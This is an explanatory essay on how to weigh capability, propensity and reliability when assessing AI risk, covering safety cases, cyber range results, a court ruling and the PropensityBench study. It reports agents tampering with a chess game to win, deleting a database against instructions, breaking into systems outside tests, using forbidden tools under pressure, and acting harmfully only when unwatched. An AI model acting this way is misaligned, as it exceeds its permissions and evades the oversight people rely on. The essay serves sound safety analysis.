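# Capability, Intention and Predictability in AI Risk Assessment

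## The question and the terms it needs

AI risk assessment means estimating how much harm an AI system is likely to do, usually before a company releases the system or lets it work with less supervision. Developers, government institutes and outside testers all carry out these assessments. Much of their disagreement is over which facts about a system best predict harm.

Suppose a hospital gives two AI agents the job of looking after patient records. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Each agent can erase the records along with every backup, so the worst that either could do is identical. One has not touched a backup in months of work, while the other occasionally clears backups when disk space runs short. Most people would say that the two don't carry the same risk, and would keep the agent with the clean history. They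 are probably right, but the hospital may not know why that agent has left the backups alone. It may have a settled tendency to do so, or its disk may never have filled up.

### The terms

Capability is what a system can do when people set it up and prompt it to do its best. An agent that breaks into a practice network when testers ask it to has that capability, even if it never would in ordinary use. Propensity is how often a system behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the code in 3 out of 100 jobs, its propensity to do so is 3%. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe the difference as one between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

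A system can be capable of doing a task well but have a propensity that makes it do the task badly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to jobs but favours one gender or age group. It could find the best allocation but regularly fails to because of this bias, and more skill would not fix that. The paper also points out that more capability does not hurt performance, whereas too much or too little of a tendency can. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a system with a moderate taste for risk does better than one that is too cautious or too reckless.

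An intention is the aim that explains an action. An agent might delete a log to hide its actions from its overseers or to free up space, and these are different intentions. When applied to AI, the word has a functional sense. Knowing a system's aim helps to predict what it will do next, whether or not the system is conscious. For example, the agent hiding its actions will look for other copies of the log. Misalignment means that a system acts on aims or reasoning that its developers and users would reject, as when an agent switches off a monitoring program because the monitoring slows its work. An honest mistake is harm that comes instead from error or missing information, such as wiping the wrong folder because two folders share a name.

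Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions. An agent that handles a refund properly 99 times in 100, and still does when the customer rewords the request, is more reliable than one that manages 80. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do, including when and how it will fail. If staff know that an agent makes almost all its mistakes on invoices in foreign currencies, they can send those invoices to a person. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses both words a little differently. It treats predictability as one part of reliability and measures it by whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that tasks it rates at 80% come out right 80% of the time. Accurate confidence ratings are one good way for people to foresee failure, but there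 are others.

Affordances are the tools, permissions and access that people give a system in use. An agent with a read-only password cannot delete a database that the same agent could delete with an administrator's password. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as possible sources of large-scale risk. It puts "lack of performance reliability" among the propensities, next to misalignment. This is defensible, since unreliability is also a tendency. But an agent that deletes files because it misreads their names needs different treatment from one that deletes them to hide something, and putting both under one heading makes that difference easy to miss.

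### Expected harm

The simplest way to put these things together is a product:

expected harm = chance that a harmful act begins × chance that it succeeds once begun × damage if it succeeds

Capability mostly affects the chance of success and the damage, while propensity affects the chance that the system makes an attempt. Affordances can change any of the three. For example, the read-only password brings the chance of a successful deletion close to zero, and a separate backup reduces the damage.

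Suppose two systems are equally capable. Each succeeds in half of the harmful acts it begins, and each success causes $1 million in damage. System A begins a harmful act once in 10,000 tasks, and System B once in 10. The expected harm per task is 1/10,000 × 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $50 for System A and 1/10 × 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 for System B. System B's expected harm is 1,000 times greater only because it begins harmful acts 1,000 times as often.

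Per-task figures make System A look safer than it is, however, because AI systems do a great many tasks. If each task is independent of the others, System A has about a 39% chance of at least one successful harmful act in 10,000 tasks, and a chance above 99% in 100,000. For losses that a company can absorb and repair, the thousandfold gap still matters, because after 100,000 tasks System A would have caused about five of them and System B about 5,000. The gap matters much less for damage that can happen only once, such as the loss of records that exist nowhere else, because both systems eventually cause it. A low propensity then only delays the damage, which helps a lot if somebody uses the time to find the fault and very little otherwise.

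Real systems can also have similar test scores and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models, so comparing only those scores would have missed the difference in reliability.

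The formula does not depend on why the act began. Sometimes an aim explains the act. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI systems, recounts an experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues in which some agents instructed to beat a chess engine tampered with the game when they were losing and disabled their opponent to force a win. In other cases, error is the likelier explanation. Rabanser and colleagues list three incidents as failures of reliability: a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The label fits the chatbot better than the database deletion, because the deletion alone does not reveal whether the assistant lost track of its instructions or reasoned its way around them.

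*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same distinction in different terms. It divides malfunction into misalignment, where a system's goals depart from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", where the system stops working as intended although nothing is wrong with its goals. Fixing misalignment would not remove pure malfunction. The chance that a system begins a harmful act is therefore the chance that it begins one by intention plus the chance that it begins one by error. If nine in ten of System B's harmful acts began in error, removing every bad intention would still leave it beginning a harmful act about every 11 tasks, and its expected harm would fall only from $50,000 to $45,000 per task.

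### Where the formula came from

This product draws on two traditions, which disagree about whether intention belongs in it. Defence analysts have long used the adage that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to what appears to be its source, a 1958 article on the Cold War arms race by the political scientist J. David Singer. Singer's version was "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Because the terms are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either term is zero. Singer was arguing about disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons over to the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

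The adage omits two of Singer's words, "perception" and "estimated". Singer was describing how one state perceives the threat from another, based on estimates of its capability and intent, and a state can be badly wrong about both. His formula measures actual danger only if the estimates are good.

The best-known example of intent outweighing capability comes from the political scientist Alexander Wendt. John Mearsheimer had argued that states must fear one another because they can never be sure of each other's intentions. Wendt (1995) replied in *Constructing International Politics* that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones. (The example was hypothetical at the time; North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006.) On Singer's product, with capability measured crudely in warheads, this ranking requires Americans to rate North Korea's hostile intent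 at more than 100 times Britain's, which is easy to believe because Britain is an ally. But Wendt went further than treating intent as a large multiplier. He argued that weapons have no fixed meaning until one knows the relationship between the states that hold them, and that the mere possibility of attack in a world without a central authority implies nothing about its probability.

Military writers have drawn practical advice from the same idea. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, calls the question of whether an opposing state will really attack "half the threat equation". He gives officers a checklist for assessing intent and ability separately. They consider, for instance, whether a threatening speech is meant for voters at home and whether the state could attack without long and visible preparation. His main example is the Soviet arsenal, which grew from 3,322 warheads at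 the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 to about 45,000 in 1986 without a nuclear attack on the United States. This shows that capability can rise more than thirteenfold with no attack following, but it is weaker evidence that the danger was small. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even, and a single peaceful outcome is compatible with that estimate.

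Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors multiply the probability of a failure by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues base their measure of agent safety on this formulation of risk, which they take from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). Their safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent violates a constraint and the average severity of its violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. This calculation does not require a judgment about intention. Neither does the US aviation regulator's target for a flight computer, which is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

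Neither tradition's methods fit the other's cases well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, uses a common security framework in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers who acts and why, so an AI system that fails by accident does not fit there, and the briefing places technical faults under vulnerability. In its example of a cyberattack, the human attackers have the malicious intent and the AI tools add capability, so intent and capability can belong to different agents. Rabanser and colleagues leave both deliberate attacks and value alignment out of their study. Their methods suit a component that breaks but were not designed for a system that chooses when to fail.

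### Where multiplying misleads

Choosing the moment matters because it lets an agent begin harmful acts when they are more likely to succeed. Suppose overseers watch 90% of an agent's tasks, and a harmful act succeeds 1% of the time when they are watching and 90% of the time when they are not. The average chance of success is about 10%. An agent that begins a harmful act by random mistake once in 1,000 tasks will complete about 99 such acts in a million tasks. An agent that begins them just as often, but only when nobody is watching, will complete about 900. A tester who multiplied the rate of starts by the average rate of success would get 99 for both agents. The formula is sound if the chance of success is measured for the acts the agent actually begins, but that number is much harder to obtain than an average.

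Safeguards raise a similar difficulty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that whether safety measures suffice depends on how capable the system is, since a restriction that contains a weak agent may not contain a strong one. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology and divides the risk of humans losing control of a system into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the evasion of monitoring. The paper's reason is that people can measure the parts when they cannot measure the whole. This seems right for finding out what is wrong with a particular model, but the parts are related, since a model with a motive to do harm also has a reason to evade monitoring.

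States have the same problem, because one state's weapons affect what another believes about its intentions, and may change the intentions themselves. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes its neighbours less secure, and they arm in turn. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, cites Singer's 1958 article as an early discussion of this spiral, so the source of the multiplication also covered one way its two terms interact.

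A factor may also be unknown. Robert Jervis, who developed the theory of the security dilemma, noted that states often cannot infer motives from military forces and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser objects that this is a logical mistake. If a state can learn nothing about another's motives from its weapons, it should not change its estimate of those motives, and assuming the worst leads to needlessly provocative policies.

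An AI system's propensity for harm is hard to measure partly because trials may be too few to reveal rare harmful acts. In 1,000 trial tasks, System B would begin about 100 harmful acts, while System A would have about a 90% chance of beginning none. But a system ten times as likely as System A to begin a harmful act would also begin none more than a third of the time. An assessor who then sets the chance of a start at 1, to be safe, is judging by capability alone. Glaser's objection applies only partly, since excessive caution about an AI system mainly makes it less useful and does not usually start an arms race. Still, the assessor has replaced an unknown number with a policy, and people who disagree about the policy will disagree about the risk even if they accept every measurement.

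The three main views differ, roughly, over what should count most in assessing risk. The first holds that assessors should judge risk mainly by what a system can do, because they can test abilities more directly than motives. This view underlies capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The second gives most weight to what a system tends or means to do, because systems with equal abilities cause very different amounts of harm depending on how often and for what purpose they use them. The third puts reliability and predictability first, because much harm begins in error and people can guard best against failures they foresee.

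## The view that capability should decide

People who judge AI risk mainly by capability argue that assessors can't rely on a system's intentions, though they rarely claim that intentions don't matter. In their view, a system's good behaviour may end when its training, owner or user changes, but its abilities are much harder to lose.

Retraining is the simplest case. A developer can turn a model that refuses to write malicious software into one that agrees, and may do so by accident while training it for something else. In the experiment that trained models to sound warm, their behaviour got worse while their benchmark scores barely changed.

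A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, can deliberately change the model. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, describes the same danger when developers publish a model's weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them, and the developer can't undo the release.

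A new user can matter as much even if the model stays the same, since a model that finds security holes for a bank's staff can also find them for a criminal. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, their intentions stay roughly constant from one model release to the next, and most of the change in risk comes from what they can now do. This is probably the best reason to watch capability when the worry is misuse by humans. It is a weaker reason when the worry is the model's own aims, which may differ between releases.

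Testers can also observe an ability fairly directly, by asking a model to break into a practice network and seeing whether it does. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may refuse break-ins consistently or only when it detects a test.

### Mearsheimer's argument about states

John Mearsheimer makes a similar case about international politics. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, that every great power has some ability to attack, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want above all to survive, and that they act rationally. Together, though not individually, these assumptions give a state reason to fear its neighbours, because a state that wrongly trusts a rival may be destroyed and has nobody to call for help. Intentions can also turn hostile quickly. Mearsheimer concludes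 that states must assume the worst about intentions and balance against capabilities, which they can measure.

Wendt's example of the British and North Korean warheads shows that states do not treat all weapons alike. Mearsheimer could answer that friendships between great powers end faster than arsenals disappear. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, went from allies to rivals within a few years of 1945.

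The argument fits AI better than it fits states in one respect. An American official who worries about Britain has to estimate only one government's intentions. Someone assessing an AI model has to consider the aims of the model, every user, anyone who might steal it and the company that can retrain it. The model's capability is common to all these cases.

The comparison with states fits AI less well in another respect, because no state can directly examine and adjust what a rival government wants. Developers can train a model's behaviour and study its internal workings, although experts dispute how much this reveals about its aims. Mearsheimer's states also plan for the worst by building up their own power, while an AI developer does so by adding safeguards or holding a product back.

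Even Mearsheimer considers geography as well as weapons. He argues that oceans limit a great power's ability to land an army on a distant coast, so states separated by water have less to fear from each other than neighbours do. A missing password limits an AI agent in roughly the same way.

### The inability argument

The most careful version of the capability view comes from work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) explains an AI developer's options by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, be in jail, or simply not steal, or the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety. The infant illustrates an inability argument, which holds that a system can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting,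 even with every restriction removed.

This view is attractive because assessors don't need to know what the model wants. If they can show that the model is unable to cause serious harm, that conclusion holds whatever its present aims, any aims it acquires later and the aims of everyone who uses it.

Suppose the worry is that a model could copy itself across the internet and earn enough money to keep running. To avoid letting it try, testers would choose a safer "proxy task" that any model capable of the dangerous task should manage, such as setting up an account on an online marketplace for piecework. They would then fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of people doing the proxy task. If it still fails, it presumably can't do the dangerous task either.

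That "presumably" rests on several claims. The proxy task has to be one that a dangerous model couldn't fail. Fine-tuning has to bring out abilities the model has but doesn't show, and Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers don't have a good understanding of when it does. The model also has to stay incapable while people use it, even as users find better prompts and tools. Finally, the red team, testers who look for ways to cause harm, has to be about as good at finding them as real attackers and the model itself.

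Testing can prove that a model has an ability, since one success is enough, but it cannot prove that a model lacks one, however many times the model fails. Clymer and colleagues' main remedy is a margin of safety, in which the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. They give GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even for GPT-2 they find it hard to rule out that later improvements in tools would make it dangerous.

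They rate tests of this kind as strong evidence that developers can already produce, but as weak on scalability because the argument fails for more capable systems. A system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that later ones would have to argue that dangerous abilities won't be used to cause unacceptable harm.

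### Zero Energy and the "Critical" rating

The most capable models reached that later stage for cyberattacks in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network built for practising attacks. The institute had deliberately built a vulnerable path into its earlier ranges, but it gave Zero Energy stronger security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

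Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the institute, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for a test of capability because a thief would do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out two other conditions that made the task itself easier. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

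The missing security team may matter a good deal, because evasion presumably counts for more when defenders are watching. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate, narrower challenges. The newer model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for the older one, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. On evasion, the newer model scored 52% and the older one 51%. Success in Zero Energy therefore depended little on evasion, where the newer model had hardly improved.

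Irregular's results also show that a margin of safety can vanish quickly. Scores on the narrow challenges rose by 6 and 15 percentage points, while the success rate on the complete network rose from 0% to 100%. Someone who followed only the narrow scores would have had little warning.

OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute thinks its results support that rating. OpenAI says a model can qualify under its framework in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new strategy against a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". Both findings may be right because "hardened" has no fixed meaning,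 which means that even a capability rating involves judgment.

Both ways of reaching the rating concern what a model can do. Neither measures how often the model would attack without being asked, how many people would ask it to, or how many of those people would get past its safeguards.

The safeguards improved along with the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through fell from 41% to 8.5%. A "Critical" rating would be the same without this improvement. But 8.5% is not very reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The chance would be higher for an attacker who learned from each refusal and lower for one whose account OpenAI flagged.

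Actual attacks have followed a different pattern from the ratings. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the agency attributed much of the rise to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

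Attackers caused this early wave of harm with fairly ordinary abilities, so an assessor who looked only at the most capable models would have missed it. The rise also came soon after a period of apparent calm, which is a reason not to treat a lack of attacks as evidence that an ability is harmless.

### The ruling on Anthropic

The same reasoning can apply to the company behind a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals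 court in Washington upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026.

Press Rundown reports that the majority held that the department had enough basis to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk under the statute. One defense of that conclusion rests on capability alone. A supplier that can retrain a model, or change what it refuses to do, could alter a tool soldiers depend on, whether or not it plans to.

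The statute is ambiguous about intent. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt or control its operation. "May" suggests that a possibility is enough, while "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest a hostile purpose. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met this definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer said at the oral argument in May that the government typically reserves the label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

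The ruling gives the capability view only limited support. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. The court therefore decided that the department had sufficient grounds for its conclusion, a lower bar than finding that Anthropic was dangerous. In April, the court had also refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

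The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached the opposite result about a parallel designation. As Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the appeals court, the two designations rest on different statutes, and the one at issue in California refers to "an adversary" where the other has "any person". The district court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, so the government's motive decided the case.

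Supporters of the designation emphasize the military's dependence on its suppliers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable worry for any army that relies on outside software. But every company that updates its own models can influence them to some extent, so that ability alone can't explain why the department singled out Anthropic. Anthropic differed because it had refused certain uses, which is evidence about its intentions. Its lawyer argued that a department unhappy with those limits could buy from someone else. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

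### Risk thresholds

A more general objection is that capability is only a stand-in for harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers limits defined directly in terms of harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Britain's nuclear regulator already takes this approach. It treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

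Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One offers its model only to hospitals and banks that want to test their defences, and the other publishes the weights. Both models fall on the same side of a capability threshold, but a risk threshold could permit the first release and forbid the second. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, once it has a product to sell, that the risk is acceptable.

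The usual reply is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. An estimate of the risk from cyberattacks might multiply the number of would-be attackers by the share who get past the safeguards, the chance that an attack succeeds and the average damage. If each of these four numbers could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81. A company that wants to release a model would also be tempted to choose low numbers.

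Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. For example, a company might choose the highest yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack that it would tolerate, then estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed that chance. The estimate would still contain errors, but the company would make it before knowing which product it would delay.

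This compromise works best while models are below the threshold. Once a model crosses it, as the Astra models have, the threshold triggers safeguards, but the company must still decide whether they are good enough. That depends on how much risk remains, so the company has to make the difficult estimate after all.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that capability is not the same as power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans have become more powerful mainly through technology, while their bodies and brains have changed little. On this view, an AI system that is very good at planning attacks has little power until people connect it to something it can attack, so society can limit the harm by controlling access. They recommend familiar engineering methods such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs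 and the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires.

They also doubt that the model is the right place to look for danger. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in how the sender uses the email. Email filters and bank checks may protect people better than any change to the model.

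This is a good objection to treating a capability score as a forecast of harm, since testing the hospital's agent alone wouldn't reveal whether its password is read-only. But access depends partly on capability. People give more permissions to systems that can do more with them, because an agent that can manage a whole network is most useful when it has access to all of it.

A capable system may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. Zero Energy tested this ability by requiring models to turn a limited foothold into control of a network. Something similar has happened outside simulations. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four developers, including OpenAI and Google, entered real systems outside the test. They mostly used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security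 practice would have stopped many of these break-ins, but the models still gained access that the testers had not intended to grant.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, Narayanan and Kapoor are making a control argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because restrictions prevent it from causing harm. Whether those restrictions work still depends on what the system can do. For example, a hospital that relies on giving its agent a read-only password still has to find out whether the agent could obtain the administrator's password.

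## The view that tendencies and intentions should count

Suppose the hospital finds that both of its agents could obtain the administrator's password. They would score the same on a capability test, but the hospital would still want to know which was more likely to look for the password, and when. People who give most weight to tendencies and intentions expect this situation to become common. If every leading model crosses the same capability threshold, the threshold no longer helps anyone choose among them.

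Supporters of this view also argue that developers rarely want to remove capability, because customers pay for it. A company can't sell an agent that finds security holes without giving it the ability to break in, but it can try to train the agent to break in only where it has permission.

### Equal tools, different choices

The most direct evidence comes from giving different models the same dangerous tools and watching what they do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios in which an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe. The other works by harmful means, and the agent is told not to use it and what damage it would do. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission. All the tools are simulated. Since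 calling either tool takes little skill, the choice between them mostly reflects tendency.

The safe tool always returns an error and an explanation that the fault lies in the software behind the tool, not in anything the agent did. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it gives up or runs out of turns, it receives a message that increases the pressure. There are 12 of these messages, and depending on the version, they concern deadlines, financial losses, scarce computing resources, the agent's possible replacement, an offer of more power, or news that hardly anyone is checking its work. In the deadline version, the time left shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The senders also become more senior, from automated notifications up to executives and board members.

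Combining each of the 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests. A model's score is the percentage of tests in which it used the forbidden tool at any point.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
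| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool at almost the same rate, 3.6% and 3.7%, so a hospital that tried both during a quiet month would have thought them equally safe. Under pressure, the rates were 12.2% and 77.8%.

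Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the rates and the models' general ability, as measured by LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Twelve models are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.5 in either direction. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both ranked high on LMArena, and under pressure one used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as the other.

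Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results, because the models answered "no" over 99% of the time when asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. The tools' names mattered more. In one scenario, the researchers changed a name beginning "force privilege escalation" to "enable direct log access mode", leaving the tool's function and the warning about it unchanged. Across all the scenarios, changes like this raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some of its apparent caution was therefore a reaction to alarming words, and real software doesn't always label its dangerous commands so clearly.

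These percentages are poor forecasts of how often an agent would misbehave at work. A real job usually offers other options, such as asking a colleague for help, but in these tests the forbidden tool is the only way to finish. The agent also has to resist at up to 13 stages, one without pressure and 12 with it, and even a small chance of giving in at each stage adds up. GPT-4o abandoned the job, which was the safe response, at about half of the stages and still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of tests. Repetition is probably not the main reason models gave in, though, because those that did usually gave in early, on average between the second and third messages. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence that models differ than evidence of how any current product would behave.

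Sehwag and colleagues add that models chose these tools "despite lacking the capability to execute such actions unaided". They didn't test this, but it is plausible for most of these models and tools. If it is right, a developer who tested only capability would have judged these models safe, although they were ready to misuse a dangerous tool as soon as somebody supplied one. Zero Energy showed that in cybersecurity the best models no longer need anyone to supply the ability. A developer who measures a bad tendency early has time to work on it before the model gains the ability, which is probably the best practical reason to measure both tendency and capability.

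### Measuring a tendency

A score of this kind depends heavily on the test. Harsher messages would presumably have raised every rate in the table. Exam designers have a similar problem, because a student's mark depends on how hard the questions are. They often use item response theory, which places the student's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. Its usual formula is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

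Here θ is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The chance of success always rises with ability, and a controls how sharply. If a is 1, a student has a 50% chance of success when ability equals difficulty, an 88% chance when ability is two points higher, and a 12% chance when it is two points lower.

More of a tendency doesn't always help, as the earlier choice between three gambles showed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit, b_l, and an upper limit, b_u, and call the range between them the "ideal band". In their formula, θ is the strength of a tendency. One curve rises around the lower limit, another falls around the upper limit, and the formula multiplies them:

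P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

The other two terms, a′ and A, are corrections that make success certain in the middle of the band and roughly 50% likely at its limits, whatever the band's width. If r is half that width, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

One of their questions asks an agent to replace a broken-down car. The red car does 19.2 miles per gallon, the blue one 14.9 and the yellow one 21.2, so yellow is the right answer. The scale runs from −3, an extreme preference for blue, to +3, an extreme preference for red. The ideal band for this question is −2 to +2, which makes r equal to 2. If a is 1, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08. The formula then gives these chances of choosing the yellow car:

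- 100% for an agent with no colour preference (θ = 0)
- 90% for one with a mild preference for red (θ = 1)
- 54% for one with a strong preference (θ = 2)
- 17% for one with an extreme preference (θ = 3)

Without the corrections, the agent with no colour preference would have only a 78% chance of success on a question it should always get right. If the upper limit is infinite, the falling curve equals 1 everywhere and the formula becomes the ordinary one. Ability is therefore the special case in which having more never lowers the chance of success.

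To measure a model, the researchers ask it a few hundred easy questions whose bands GPT-4.1 has already assigned by following a written guide. They then find the value of θ that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. They tested 12 models for four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding or seeking risk, introversion or extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism" (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). Without special instructions, the small model Llama 3.2 scored +1.28 for colour, a clear preference for red, and −2.79 for risk, close to the reckless end of the scale.

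The researchers also told each model to adopt each tendency at seven different strengths. In most cases the measured tendency followed the instruction closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9, which is good evidence that the method detects real changes in behaviour. The result also supports people who judge risk by capability. If a few lines of instruction can change a tendency this much, the tendency belongs to the model and its instructions together, and these people worry that it will change when a model gets a new user. One exception was the model Nemotron, which hardly responded to instructions about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12, and a developer would want a model's refusal to do harm to be equally hard to change.

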